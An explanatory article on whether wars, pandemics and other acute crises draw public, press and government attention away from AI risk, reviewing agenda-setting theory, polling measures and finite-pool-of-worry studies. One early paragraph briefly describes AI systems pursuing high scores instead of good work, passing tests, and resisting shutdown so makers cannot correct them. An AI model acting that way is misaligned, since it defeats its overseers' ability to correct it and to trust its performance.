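# Crowding Out of AI Risk Attention by Wars and Acute Crises

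## What crowding out means and how attention is measured

Crowding out happens when the arrival of one problem reduces the attention or resources given to another. Media scholars have studied it in environmental news, which tends to shrink when a war or a recession begins. People who work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an acute crisis might similarly draw the attention of the public, the press and governments away from AI just when decisions about it matter most. An acute crisis is a war, pandemic, financial crash or political emergency that demands a response within days or weeks.

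According to the crowding-out argument, when a crisis begins, attention moves to it and away from AI. Governments or companies then delay or drop measures that would have made AI safer, which leaves the danger from AI higher than it would have been. Each step can fail on its own, though people who make the argument often assume that the first leads to all the others.

A crisis may not take attention from AI at all. It has to displace something, but that could as easily be tax policy or sport, and a war fought with AI-guided weapons may put AI in the news more often. News about one issue has raised concern about another before. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, followed American news and polls for 48 weeks around the 1991 Gulf War. News about the war and news about the federal deficit each drew concern away from the other issue, but both raised concern about recession,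 probably because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy.

Lost attention may also not slow policy. Officials who draft technical standards keep working on them when AI is out of the news, and some bills pass more easily when few people are watching. Other bills had stalled before the crisis, which is then wrongly blamed for the delay. Even a delay that the crisis did cause increases the danger from AI only if the measure would have worked, and a crisis that limits AI companies' access to chips or capital may slow the danger as well as the response. The danger can also grow without any loss of attention, for instance if a government at war follows AI closely and rushes it into use.

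So evidence for one link is only weak evidence for the next. If each of the three links held in seven out of ten crises, given that the link before it had held, all three would hold in about one crisis in three.

### AI risk and the label "slow-moving"

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, above all AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well on some chosen measure, and they only partly understand what results. Such a system can end up pursuing high scores instead of good work, and still behave well in tests. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but a serious concern in systems that outdo people at planning, research and breaking into computers, and that act with little supervision. Almost any goal gives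 such a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off, and its makers might no longer be able to correct it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. The term "AI risk" is also much narrower than "AI" as a public issue, which includes jobs, copyright, schools and the electricity that data centres use, so someone angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on AI risk.

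AI risk is usually classed as a slow-moving risk, one that builds without a single event forcing a response. Capabilities grow from one model to the next, and the worst harms lie in the future. Climate change is the usual comparison, and much of the research on crowding out concerns it. But some forecasters expect AI to match or beat the best human experts at most work within a few years. If they are right, the label is misleading, because it reflects the lack of immediate pressure on legislatures to act rather than how fast the risk is approaching. A year lost to a war would then be a large part of the time remaining, and AI might produce an acute crisis of its own.

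### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Crowding out is most obvious when attention falls, for example when newspapers run fewer stories about AI in the month after a war begins than in the month before. Attention can also keep growing, but more slowly than it would have without the war. Or attention can hold steady while action is delayed, for example when legislators keep discussing an AI bill but work on emergency funding during the hours they would have spent passing it.

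For AI, slower growth in attention is the outcome most likely to escape notice. In polling by the research firm Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues but had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other. If a crisis halved such a gain, a chart would still show a rise, and readers would conclude that nothing had happened. This would still be crowding out, because attention would be lower than it would have been without the crisis.

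Postponed action requires different evidence, from calendars, votes and missed deadlines, because it would not appear in opinion polls. It also requires a different remedy, since a publicity campaign does little for a bill that already has supporters and needs only an afternoon of debate.

The measures can easily diverge. Suppose a country's news outlets publish 10,000 stories in an ordinary week, 300 of them about AI. Then a war breaks out, and the outlets add thousands of stories about it. The number of AI stories also rises, because a new model happens to come out that week.

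| | Week before the war | First week of the war | That same week without the war (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 10,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Stories about AI | 300 | 400 | 450 |
| AI's share | 3% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The number of AI stories rose by a third, but AI's share of the news fell. A specialist who reads every AI story had more to read, but someone who reads twenty random news stories a week would have seen slightly fewer about AI on average. If the last column is right, AI coverage would have grown by 50 more stories that week without the war.

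Count and share can diverge in this way only where the total can grow, as it can online. Zhu described the older outlets as a constant "news-pie." A network newscast of about 22 minutes had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually carried eight. When the number of slots is fixed, a story about the war replaces another story, so the displaced topic's count and share both fall. A study of front pages will therefore tend to find more displacement than a study of everything the same newspapers publish.

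### What each measure misses

A group's agenda is the short list of problems it is attending to at a given time. Zhu separated the agendas of interest groups, the media, the audience and individual policymakers from the policy agenda, which is what government as a whole decides to put first. Each of the usual measures of attention covers only one of these agendas.

The oldest measure of public attention is the "most important problem" question, which George Gallup devised in the 1930s. Gallup (2026) still asks Americans to name in their own words "the most important problem facing this country today". Researchers use the answers to measure salience, or how important people say an issue is relative to others. The wording suits a recession much better than AI risk, which is worldwide and mostly lies in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*,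 tested how much the wording matters for global warming. In September 2009 they gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. When asked instead for the most serious future problem for the world if nobody acted to stop it, 25% named global warming or the environment and 10% named the economy. A telephone survey two months later found a similar jump, from 2% to 21%.

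The higher figure is not accurate either, because a question about unchecked future threats prompts people to think of them. But the experiment does mean that a low score on the standard question is poor evidence of indifference. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers mostly follow how bad people think a problem is at present, and that asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps. People who care a great deal about peace, for example, will seldom mention it in peacetime.

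Two more defects matter especially for crowding out. The first is that if each person gives one answer, every new mention of a war replaces a mention of something else, even if nobody has stopped caring about anything. The second is that an issue few people mention has little room to fall. In the CBS News and *New York Times* polls that Yeager and colleagues reviewed, mentions of the environment or global warming never rose above 3% between 2007 and 2009, while mentions of the economy and unemployment reached 61% in January 2009. Even if the financial crash had eliminated concern about the climate, the results of these polls would barely have changed. In a survey of a thousand people, only ten respondents name an issue that scores 1%.

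Some pollsters accept several answers. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), Americans could list up to five problems they wanted their government to work on in the coming year, and AI did not make the top ten. Allowing more answers reduces competition between issues but does not end it. Zhu cited studies with no limit in which people still named four or five issues at most.

Pollsters also have to group open-ended answers into categories, and the grouping can decide the ranking. In April 2026, after the Iran war had led voters' answers for several weeks, Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) put the economy back in first place with 29%. The war was close behind at 25%, but only because the pollsters combined "Iran" (12%), "foreign policy" (10%) and "war" (3%). With finer categories, every issue looks small. In WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan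 Splits*, an analysis of surveys from 2023 to 2025, the most common term was "inflation", which no more than 7.5% of respondents gave.

Multiple-choice lists avoid the sorting but can measure concern only about the issues they include. Gracia and Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, reported how 5,103 adults rated 13 national problems in April 2026, two months into the Iran war. AI was not among the 13. People rated each problem separately, so they could express concern about one without giving up another, an advantage over the "most important problem" question. The way a list is presented can also change partway through a series. YouGov's weekly tracker, *Most important issues facing the US*, began showing respondents every issue at once in June 2025; until then, they had first rated the issues and then chosen among those they rated highest.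 Comparing spring 2025 with spring 2026 in that series therefore means comparing answers to two different questions.

Story counts measure the media agenda, and they depend on the search term. A search for "artificial intelligence" returns stories about share prices, school cheating and new products as well as AI risk, so total AI coverage can rise while coverage of the risk falls. A plain count also gives a paragraph on an inside page the same weight as a front-page investigation.

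Counts of hearings and bills measure government attention more directly. Both are publicly recorded and dated, but bills are easy to introduce and most never advance. Committees also schedule hearings well ahead, so a count may not fall until some time after legislators have turned to other issues. Polls of insiders are a partial substitute. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staff placed AI and data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November elections. That figure measures the staff's predictions about voters rather than how they spend their own time, and it combines AI risk with local disputes over electricity and land.

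The crowding-out claim is that officials who understand AI end up working on sanctions or vaccines instead, and staff time measures this most directly. It is also the hardest measure to observe from outside, because few offices publish how their staff divide their time, and an official may keep the AI title while doing other work. Budget lines are much easier to find, and Zhu considered them the best measure of the policy agenda because they record what a government gave up as well as what it chose. But if a government sets its budget once a year, the effect of a spring crisis may not appear until the following year, and a line marked "AI" may cover buying the technology as well as making it safe.

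### Why a fall after a crisis does not prove crowding out

Even when a good measure shows attention to AI falling after a war begins, the decline may have started earlier. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who named the environment as a priority fell from 21% in December 2024 to 12% in December 2025. If the second survey had taken place four months later, the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, would have seemed the obvious cause. No foreign emergency seems to have caused the 2025 decline, since mentions of foreign policy other than immigration also fell in the same survey, from 35% to 25%.

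A fall in other worries during a war may also have a different cause. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026) reported on a poll from March 2026, as the war intensified. Averaged over 16 domestic issues (AI was again not on the list), the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" had fallen from 46% to 43% in a year. The average had dropped from 42% to 30% among Republicans, but only from 52% to 51% among Democrats. A war that crowded out domestic worries in general should have done so in both parties. Gallup's explanation is that people worry less when their own party holds the presidency, and that Republican opinion had now caught up with the change of government.

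Both examples lack a comparison. The effect of a crisis is the difference between the attention a problem received and the attention it would have received without the crisis. Researchers can't observe the latter, so they have to estimate it. For example, *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021) used data from 34 Swiss news outlets, which published about 1.06 million items between April 2019 and October 2020. It fitted a statistical model to climate coverage up to the end of January 2020 and projected that coverage forward as if no pandemic had occurred. Actual coverage was 46% below the projection, or about 60 fewer articles a day.

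A gap that large is hard to explain without the pandemic, but its exact size depends on the projection. The model was fitted to ten months of unusually high interest in climate change in Switzerland, with school strikes, a national election, and Greta Thunberg's appearances in New York and Lausanne. Some of that interest would probably have faded even without the pandemic, in which case 46% is too high. The pandemic also pushed climate protest online, so part of the fall may reflect a shortage of events to report rather than editors' decisions not to cover them.

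The projection is harder still for AI because coverage has been rising and jumps with each major product release. Almost any crisis will seem to have crowded AI out if the forecast extends the steepest recent growth, but hardly any will if it assumes a plateau. A comparison with a country that the crisis barely touched would help, but much AI news in every country comes from the same few American companies, and a large war reaches most countries' front pages.

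## Why governments and publics attend to few problems at a time

Anyone estimating how much attention AI would have received without a war needs some idea of how attention changes in peacetime. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American interest in a domestic problem seldom stays high for long, even when the problem remains largely unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle. If it applies to AI risk, public interest would eventually fade in peacetime too, and people might blame a war for a decline that would have happened anyway.

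### Downs's five stages

The cycle begins with a pre-problem stage, in which a bad condition already exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but few other people. A dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, then triggers what Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People suddenly fear the problem and expect society to solve it quickly. In the third stage they realise what a solution would require, including sacrifices by large groups who benefit from things as they are. Cars cause smog, for instance, but millions of people want to keep driving.

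Interest then declines gradually. Some people become discouraged, others suppress the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By this time another issue has usually begun to alarm the public, and its novelty draws people away. In the final, post-problem stage, the old issue gets only occasional bursts of interest, but on average it still receives more attention than before its discovery. The agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak almost always survive. In Downs's account, a competing issue therefore speeds up a decline that cost and boredom have already started.

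A problem's fall from the top of the agenda can do less harm than it seems to. *Environment an enduring concern*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of polls on the environment, the problem Downs had used as his example. People had largely stopped naming pollution and ecology among the biggest problems, but their support for environmental protection had lasted. *Changing Homeland Security*, an essay on the London bombings of July 2005, called it "not a bad thing" that homeland security had slid from the top of the American domestic agenda into routine grants and bureaucracy.

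Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These usually harm a minority, often less than 15% of the population, so most people have no constant reminder of them. They come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting, or no longer are, as happened with riots when television stopped showing them every night.

AI risk fits this pattern best in who benefits. AI companies and their investors gain from building advanced systems quickly, and many users gain too, so all of them would lose something from restraint. It fits less well in who is harmed. Hardly anyone has yet suffered the large-scale harm that defines AI risk, so most people have no personal reason to keep thinking about it, but there is also no injured minority to keep demanding action. If the harm came, it might reach almost everyone. A new model or a strange chatbot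 conversation makes an exciting story, but much of the evidence about AI risk comes from technical tests that are hard to film.

The cycle could do more damage with AI than with the problems Downs had in mind. He believed that problems such as racism, poverty and malnutrition were usually far worse before the public noticed them than afterwards. Losing interest in a shrinking problem does limited harm, but the danger from AI is more likely to grow as systems become more capable, so interest could fade while the danger is still rising.

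### The record of federal agencies

Downs relied on his own impression of events. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in the structure of the American federal government (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). They recorded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. They treated each event as a sign of political interest because changing an agency often takes a law or a similar measure.

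Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Commerce and agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, and energy and health in the 1970s. Activity then fell, but in the five areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, it stayed on average 66% above its level before the peak, much as Downs would have expected. Their tables only partly support that figure. Education, one of the five, peaked in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, so there is no later period to compare. In transportation the change was small, from about 20 events a decade before the peak to 22 in the decade after it.

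Public concern and government activity also rose and fell roughly together. Peters and Hogwood compared the federal record with 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, concern and organisational change peaked in the same decade, and in four more, organisational change peaked a decade later. Decades are a coarse unit for studying wars, though, since a war can begin and end within one.

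Peters and Hogwood did not expect wars to follow Downs's cycle. Americans could not get bored with the Second World War and move on, because it continued regardless of how they felt. Between 1942 and 1945, Gallup often changed its question to ask for the most important problem "other than winning the war". A problem that holds people's interest only through novelty is at a disadvantage against one that makes new demands on them every day.

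### Why attention sometimes lasts

Later critics found the cycle incomplete. In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, Nisbet and Huge (2006) summarised complaints that Downs had not explained what drives attention up and down, and had neglected how people define an issue and how competing issues influence attention. Other critics have added that he ignored both the links between issues and the ability of new institutions to sustain attention. These criticisms are partly unfair, because Downs did write that a new issue can draw people to it, that parts of an old issue can become attached to a new one, and that agencies outlive public interest. But he did not explain how to tell when such links or agencies would be strong enough to stop the decline.

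In the American gun control debate, the decline in attention stopped. *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?* (Goss and Lacombe, 2023) studied about 4,400 items from the letters pages of four American newspapers between 1980 and 2019. Supporters of stricter gun laws used to mobilise after notorious shootings and then lose energy, while gun owners stayed active. More recently, the supporters have kept writing too. Goss and Lacombe attribute this persistence to repeated threats, from both mass shootings and efforts to loosen the law, combined with hostility between the parties, which gave partisans a reason to respond to each new threat.

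Editors choose which letters to print, so the series partly measures their interest. Still, the case suggests that one alarming AI incident would not keep the public engaged for years. Repeated incidents might, particularly if the parties took opposite sides, but that split could also make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both.

### Arenas with limited room

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argue that problems compete for attention in public arenas such as the news media and political institutions. In their model, each arena has a carrying capacity, which limits how many problems it can deal with at once. Unless that capacity grows, a problem that gains a place is likely to push another out. A few problems become very prominent, some get moderate attention, and most get very little.

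How much attention a problem gets depends only partly on how serious it is. People also compete over how to describe it, and it needs sustained drama to stay in view. Attention in one institution can lead to attention in another. A newspaper investigation may lead to a legislative hearing, which then produces more news. So a problem that drops out of the news may get less attention from legislators too.

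Individuals also have limited attention. As Zhu summarised the argument, people worry first about problems that affect them directly, and have only "surplus compassion" left for the rest. A war that raises fuel prices or sends relatives to fight becomes a direct concern for many people. For most of them, AI risk is still one of the less direct concerns that compete for the remaining compassion.

Maratea (2008), in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, argued that the internet might give campaigners unlimited room for their claims, but that audiences still had limited time to read them.

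Nisbet and Huge described a news story that had to compete with a political emergency. In September 2000, campaigners found that taco shells contained StarLink, a genetically modified maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed. Food companies recalled millions of boxes of taco shells and similar products. Press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but remained modest compared with coverage of other issues, and regulation changed little. The presidential election and the dispute over Florida's votes dominated political news then.

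Nisbet and Huge blamed the timing only in part, and later events support their caution. In late December, reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known as early as 1997 that StarLink had entered human food. The Florida dispute was over by then, yet editors still left the story mainly to business and science reporters, as they had done with biotechnology for decades. The dispute probably made it harder to turn StarLink into a political scandal, but this newsroom habit was also an obstacle.

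### Zhu's zero-sum theory

Zhu turned the idea of limited room into an equation. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so any new concern about a war must come from people who had been concerned about something else. His equation gives the change in public concern about one issue, here called the main issue, from one period to the next:

ΔP = b · Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c · Σ(Nᵢ × P)

P is the share of people who named the main issue in the previous period, and ΔP is the change in that share. M is the number of news stories about the main issue in the previous period. Qᵢ is the share of people who named competing issue i, and Nᵢ is the number of stories about it. Σ adds up the results for all competing issues, and b and c measure how strongly news changes people's minds.

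The part of the equation before the minus sign represents recruitment, when people shift their concern from other issues to the main one because of news about it. The part after the minus sign represents defection, when news about other issues shifts people's concern away from the main one.

Suppose that AI risk has a single competitor, a war, and that 2% of people name AI risk and 40% name the war. Let b and c both be 0.001. In a week with 20 stories about AI risk and 300 about the war, recruitment adds 0.8 percentage points to AI risk's share (0.001 × 20 × 40) and defection removes 0.6 (0.001 × 300 × 2), so the share rises slightly despite the war. If editors cut the AI stories to five, recruitment adds only 0.2 points and the share falls by 0.4. When b and c are equal and coverage is steady, the ratio between the two shares moves towards the ratio between the two story counts, so in the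 long run doubling the war coverage changes the ratio of shares as much as halving the AI coverage.

Zhu's Gulf War study tested this equation on the three problems Americans named most often at the time: the federal budget deficit, the war and the recession. He measured public concern with 16 national polls. He measured coverage by counting stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news between June 1990 and April 1991.

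| News about | People already worried about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The deficit | The war | Drew them to the deficit |
| The war | The deficit | Drew them to the war |
| The deficit | The recession | Concern about the recession rose |
| The war | The recession | Concern about the recession rose |
| The recession | The deficit | Possibly drew them to the recession, but not statistically significant |
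| The recession | The war | Possibly drew them to the recession, but not statistically significant |

The deficit and the war drew public attention from each other about equally strongly (coefficients of about 0.53 and 0.47), but at different times. Deficit news drew attention from the war around the federal government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew attention from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as American-led forces built up before the fighting.

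Zhu concluded that four of the six relationships fitted his theory, but the estimates for two of those four, both involving recession news, were too uncertain to rule out chance. The remaining two relationships were the opposite of what a zero-sum contest would produce.

The data were also limited. The three issues accounted for only about 40% of poll answers, so the test could not detect shifts in concern from other problems to the war. Zhu had 16 polls for 48 weeks and estimated most of the weekly figures by drawing straight lines between polls. He also used national totals, which cannot show whether any particular person switched from one worry to another.

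Zhu's later study with Winson Peng, which covered a longer period of about 60 years of the American public agenda, is consistent with his two clear results. According to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from Zhu's research centre, the study found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and coexistence. Zhu had always allowed for exceptions, and cited research in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Competition is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for AI and a war, but a weak one if reporters treat AI as part of the war.

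### One problem at a time at the top

Governments can divide their attention in a way that individuals cannot. Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, drew on Herbert Simon's distinction between serial processing, which means handling one issue, or a few, at a time, and parallel processing, which means handling many at once by giving each to different people.

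In the United States, Congress as a whole and the president deal with prominent issues one at a time. Policy subsystems, which are communities of specialists from agencies, legislative committees and interest groups, handle thousands of other issues in parallel. These specialists bargain with one another and make small adjustments as circumstances change. During a war, AI specialists could keep testing models, drafting technical standards and preparing bills. They could not pass a law giving regulators new powers over AI companies, because that would need the attention of Congress as a whole and the president.

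Peters and Hogwood's counts show that a huge expansion in defence in the 1940s left room for a good deal of other work in the same decade. They recorded 250 changes to defence organisations in the 1940s, up from 13 between 1933 and 1939, but also 316 changes outside defence. Changes in health rose from 3 to 15 and in housing from 16 to 32, while those in commerce fell from 102 to 71 and in agriculture from 55 to 38. The counts cannot show what the war prevented, because the 1940s figures include several years of peace and because commerce and agriculture had just been through the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's recovery programme.

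Policymaking out of public view tends to favour those who already have access to policymakers. Baumgartner and colleagues call a subsystem a "policy monopoly" when a single interest dominates it with the help of a widely accepted image of the subject. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated the technology with progress and expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents got people to associate nuclear power with danger and environmental damage as well. Nisbet and Huge found that industry and scientists usually have special access when agencies make decisions about new technologies, whereas consumer groups and other campaigners have more influence in Congress. If a war keeps AI off Congress's agenda, AI policy may continue to develop, but with AI companies in a stronger position to shape it.

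Agencies are also affected by their leaders' priorities. May, Workman and Jones (2008), in *Organizing attention*, noted that federal agencies face demands ranging from routine directives to exceptional orders to change priorities, and argued that an agency's response depends on how it organises its attention. A separate AI office with its own staff would presumably be harder to divert to a war than a few officials who also handled cyber-security.

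### Institutional friction and sudden change

Major policy changes usually require an issue to leave the subsystem of specialists who normally handle it. American crime policy left its subsystem in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a large crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice, adjusted for inflation, doubled between 1969 and 1972. Crime policy then returned to the specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say whether the press, the public or Congress had started the surge, because each reinforced the others.

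Punctuated equilibrium is a pattern of long periods of stability with occasional bursts of change. It arises partly from institutional friction, the resistance that rules and decision costs create. A legislator can ask a question in an afternoon, but a new law needs many people to agree. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares the process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, until they slip suddenly. The slip is violent because of the stored pressure, and doesn't need an unusually strong push at that moment.

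If governments responded to all their problems in proportion, changes in their activity should roughly follow a bell curve, because thousands of largely separate trends would average out. Friction should instead produce more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve would, and fewer moderate ones. Researchers can test for this pattern by measuring kurtosis, which rises as more of the changes are either tiny or extreme.

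Baumgartner and colleagues examined several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Kurtosis was well above the bell-curve value in every series. In each country, it was higher for institutions where decisions were harder to make. It was lowest for the information that governments receive, higher for legislative activity, and highest for final outputs such as budgets. The distribution of annual changes in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003 had the same shape.

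The pattern appears in three quite different political systems, so it is probably not peculiar to the United States. But the shape of a distribution cannot show when a particular jump will come, what will cause it, or whether policy was stable beforehand because attention was scarce or because of other obstacles. A rule requiring a large majority, for example, would keep policy stable for years even if legislators had unlimited time.

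### What the theories predict for AI risk in a war

Downs's cycle implies that interest in AI risk would fade with or without a war once people understood what they would have to give up to restrain AI. If so, the decline should be visible before the war or continue through it at a similar pace, and interest should not return when the war ends. If interest fell when a war began during the early alarm, the cycle would not explain the decline.

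Direct displacement should follow the course of the war more closely. Under Zhu's theory, concern about AI risk falls as war coverage grows relative to AI coverage, and recovers as the balance shifts back. Hilgartner and Bosk's model suggests that the loss will be greatest where space is most limited, such as front pages and evening news programmes, and for the least dramatic aspects of AI risk. Both predictions are less likely to hold if AI becomes part of the war story, as the recession did in 1990, though the extra coverage might not be about AI risk.

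Baumgartner and colleagues' account implies that during a war, leaders would make fewer speeches about AI risk and legislatures would hold fewer votes on it, while specialists would continue to issue guidance and draft bills. Major laws would be delayed, and pressure for them might build until a later event opened a policy window, a short period in which a large change can pass. The number of official AI documents could therefore hold steady through the war even though no one was making the decisions that only leaders can make.

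## Whether people worry less about one threat when another appears

People who stop naming AI as an important problem during a war may have become less worried about it, or they may be just as worried but preoccupied with the war. Those who are still worried may support new AI rules even when they are not following the subject, and a single news story may be enough to bring their attention back to it. Those who have stopped worrying have to be persuaded again.

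Psychologists distinguish two hypotheses. Under the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Under the finite pool of attention hypothesis, people who pay more attention to one threat pay less attention to others, whether or not their level of worry changes. Most tests of both hypotheses concern climate change, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave most of the world a serious new worry within a few weeks.

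### Worry as a limited supply, or as something that spreads

*Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) traces the idea that worry is a limited resource to Linville and Fischer (1991). The psychologist Elke Weber used the idea in a 1997 chapter to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) treats that chapter as the origin of the hypothesis. The reasoning, which resembles the argument about "surplus compassion", is that worrying takes mental and emotional effort, and everyday troubles leave little of it for distant problems such as climate change.

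For years there was little direct evidence. In the first test, Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) showed some farmers a forecast of a very dry spring and others a record of past seasons. Those who saw the forecast reported more concern about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty. This fits the hypothesis, but only 14 farmers took part, so one or two unusually anxious people could have produced the difference.

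According to the rival theory, affect generalisation, worry about one threat spreads to others. ("Affect" is the psychologists' term for feeling or mood.) Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event. The readers then gave higher estimates of how common many other dangers were, including dangers unlike the one in the report. If a war had the same effect, people would worry more about AI.

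A war might both use up some of people's capacity for worry and put them in a more fearful mood. If the two effects cancelled out, a survey would find no change.

Ekinci and Van Lange tested the competing theories in May 2021. They randomly assigned 402 British adults to read a short text about either the pandemic or the history of doors, then measured their environmental behaviour and intentions. The pandemic text made people more anxious but did not change what they did or planned to do for the environment. A second experiment, on helping refugees, had the same result. In both experiments, people who felt personally closer to the pandemic tended to be more willing to act. This fits affect generalisation, but the finding was exploratory and compared people who already differed from one another.

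The first experiment had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so reading about the pandemic probably did not displace much environmental motivation. But the control group, who read about doors, had also lived through more than a year of the pandemic, so one more text about it may have added little to anyone's worries.

### The dispute over the 2008 crash

Before the pandemic, supporters of the finite pool of worry hypothesis relied heavily on evidence from the recession that followed the 2008 financial crash. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who considered climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009. Weber (2010) and Lorraine Whitmarsh (2011) also linked the recession to a loss of concern, which Whitmarsh described as "expressed through doubt about the reality or severity of the issue".

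Ekinci and Van Lange noted another possible explanation, from Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017). Americans may have been responding to political cues, the signals that politicians and other prominent partisans give their supporters about what to believe. Congress was debating limits on greenhouse gas emissions in 2009, so party leaders had good reason to talk and disagree about climate change.

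The two explanations predict that concern about the climate would fall most in different groups. If financial worry displaced it, the drop should have been largest among people who had lost jobs or savings, whichever party they supported. If people were following political cues, the drop should have been largest among supporters of politicians who opposed the limits. National totals such as Pew's do not show which groups changed, and a comparison of 2006 with 2009 also includes about two years before the crash.

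Even if the recession was the cause, it may have given people a motive to doubt the climate problem rather than used up a limited capacity for worry. Limiting emissions costs money, so someone who fears for their job has a motive to believe that the problem is smaller than scientists think. A war could create a similar motive to doubt AI risk if people came to see rapid AI development as necessary for national defence. Those doubts might outlast the war, whereas worry about AI that the war had only displaced should return when it ends.

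### Climate worry during the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues had a much better comparison because they surveyed the same people twice, which let them measure how each person's views had changed. They surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after about three months of fairly strict lockdown. The team included Whitmarsh, whose earlier work had supported the hypothesis.

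Concern about climate change barely changed. Answers to three of the survey's four questions about how serious climate change was showed no significant change. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly on four questions out of five. When the researchers asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the United Kingdom, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change.

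Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell. The team also collected about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total in those later months, too few to have caused this drop by enlarging the total.

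Other events in the 14 months between the surveys, including school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests, Australian wildfires and a British law committing the country to net-zero emissions by 2050, might have raised concern about the climate and so hidden a fall that the pandemic caused. Evensen and colleagues doubted this because only 3% of their sample said that they or a relative had taken part in a school strike, and people who had heard about the protests, fires and floods had not changed their views more than others. A more basic limitation is that the questions were about how serious people believed climate change to be, and someone can believe that a problem is extremely serious but seldom worry about it.

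In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) studied the United States, Italy and China using people's reports of their own attention and worry, along with data from Twitter and the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A large American sample followed over time confirmed the result. People who worried more about one threat also tended to worry more about the other, and a belief that the two were connected did not fully explain this. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

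*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a "finite pool of worry"* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022), a Norwegian study of 7,998 people, found that their concern about climate change had fallen slightly. But the fall was unrelated to how much they worried about infection. If one worry had displaced the other, those most afraid of the virus should have lost the most concern about the climate.

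Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, a study of Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021. They found that when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people tweeted less about climate change, and those tweets were less negative. They read both results as support for the finite pool of worry.

### Why the studies disagree

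Distinguishing attention from worry resolves much of the disagreement. Tweet counts measure attention because they depend on what people choose to write about. Like Smirnov and Hsieh, Evensen and colleagues found that tweets about climate change fell, but the people they surveyed considered climate change about as serious as before. Someone worried about both threats may post about the one that has closed their children's school.

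The change in tone is closer to a measure of worry, but it covers only people who were still tweeting about climate change. If the most alarmed users had switched to tweeting about the pandemic, the remaining climate tweets would have sounded calmer even if nobody had become less worried.

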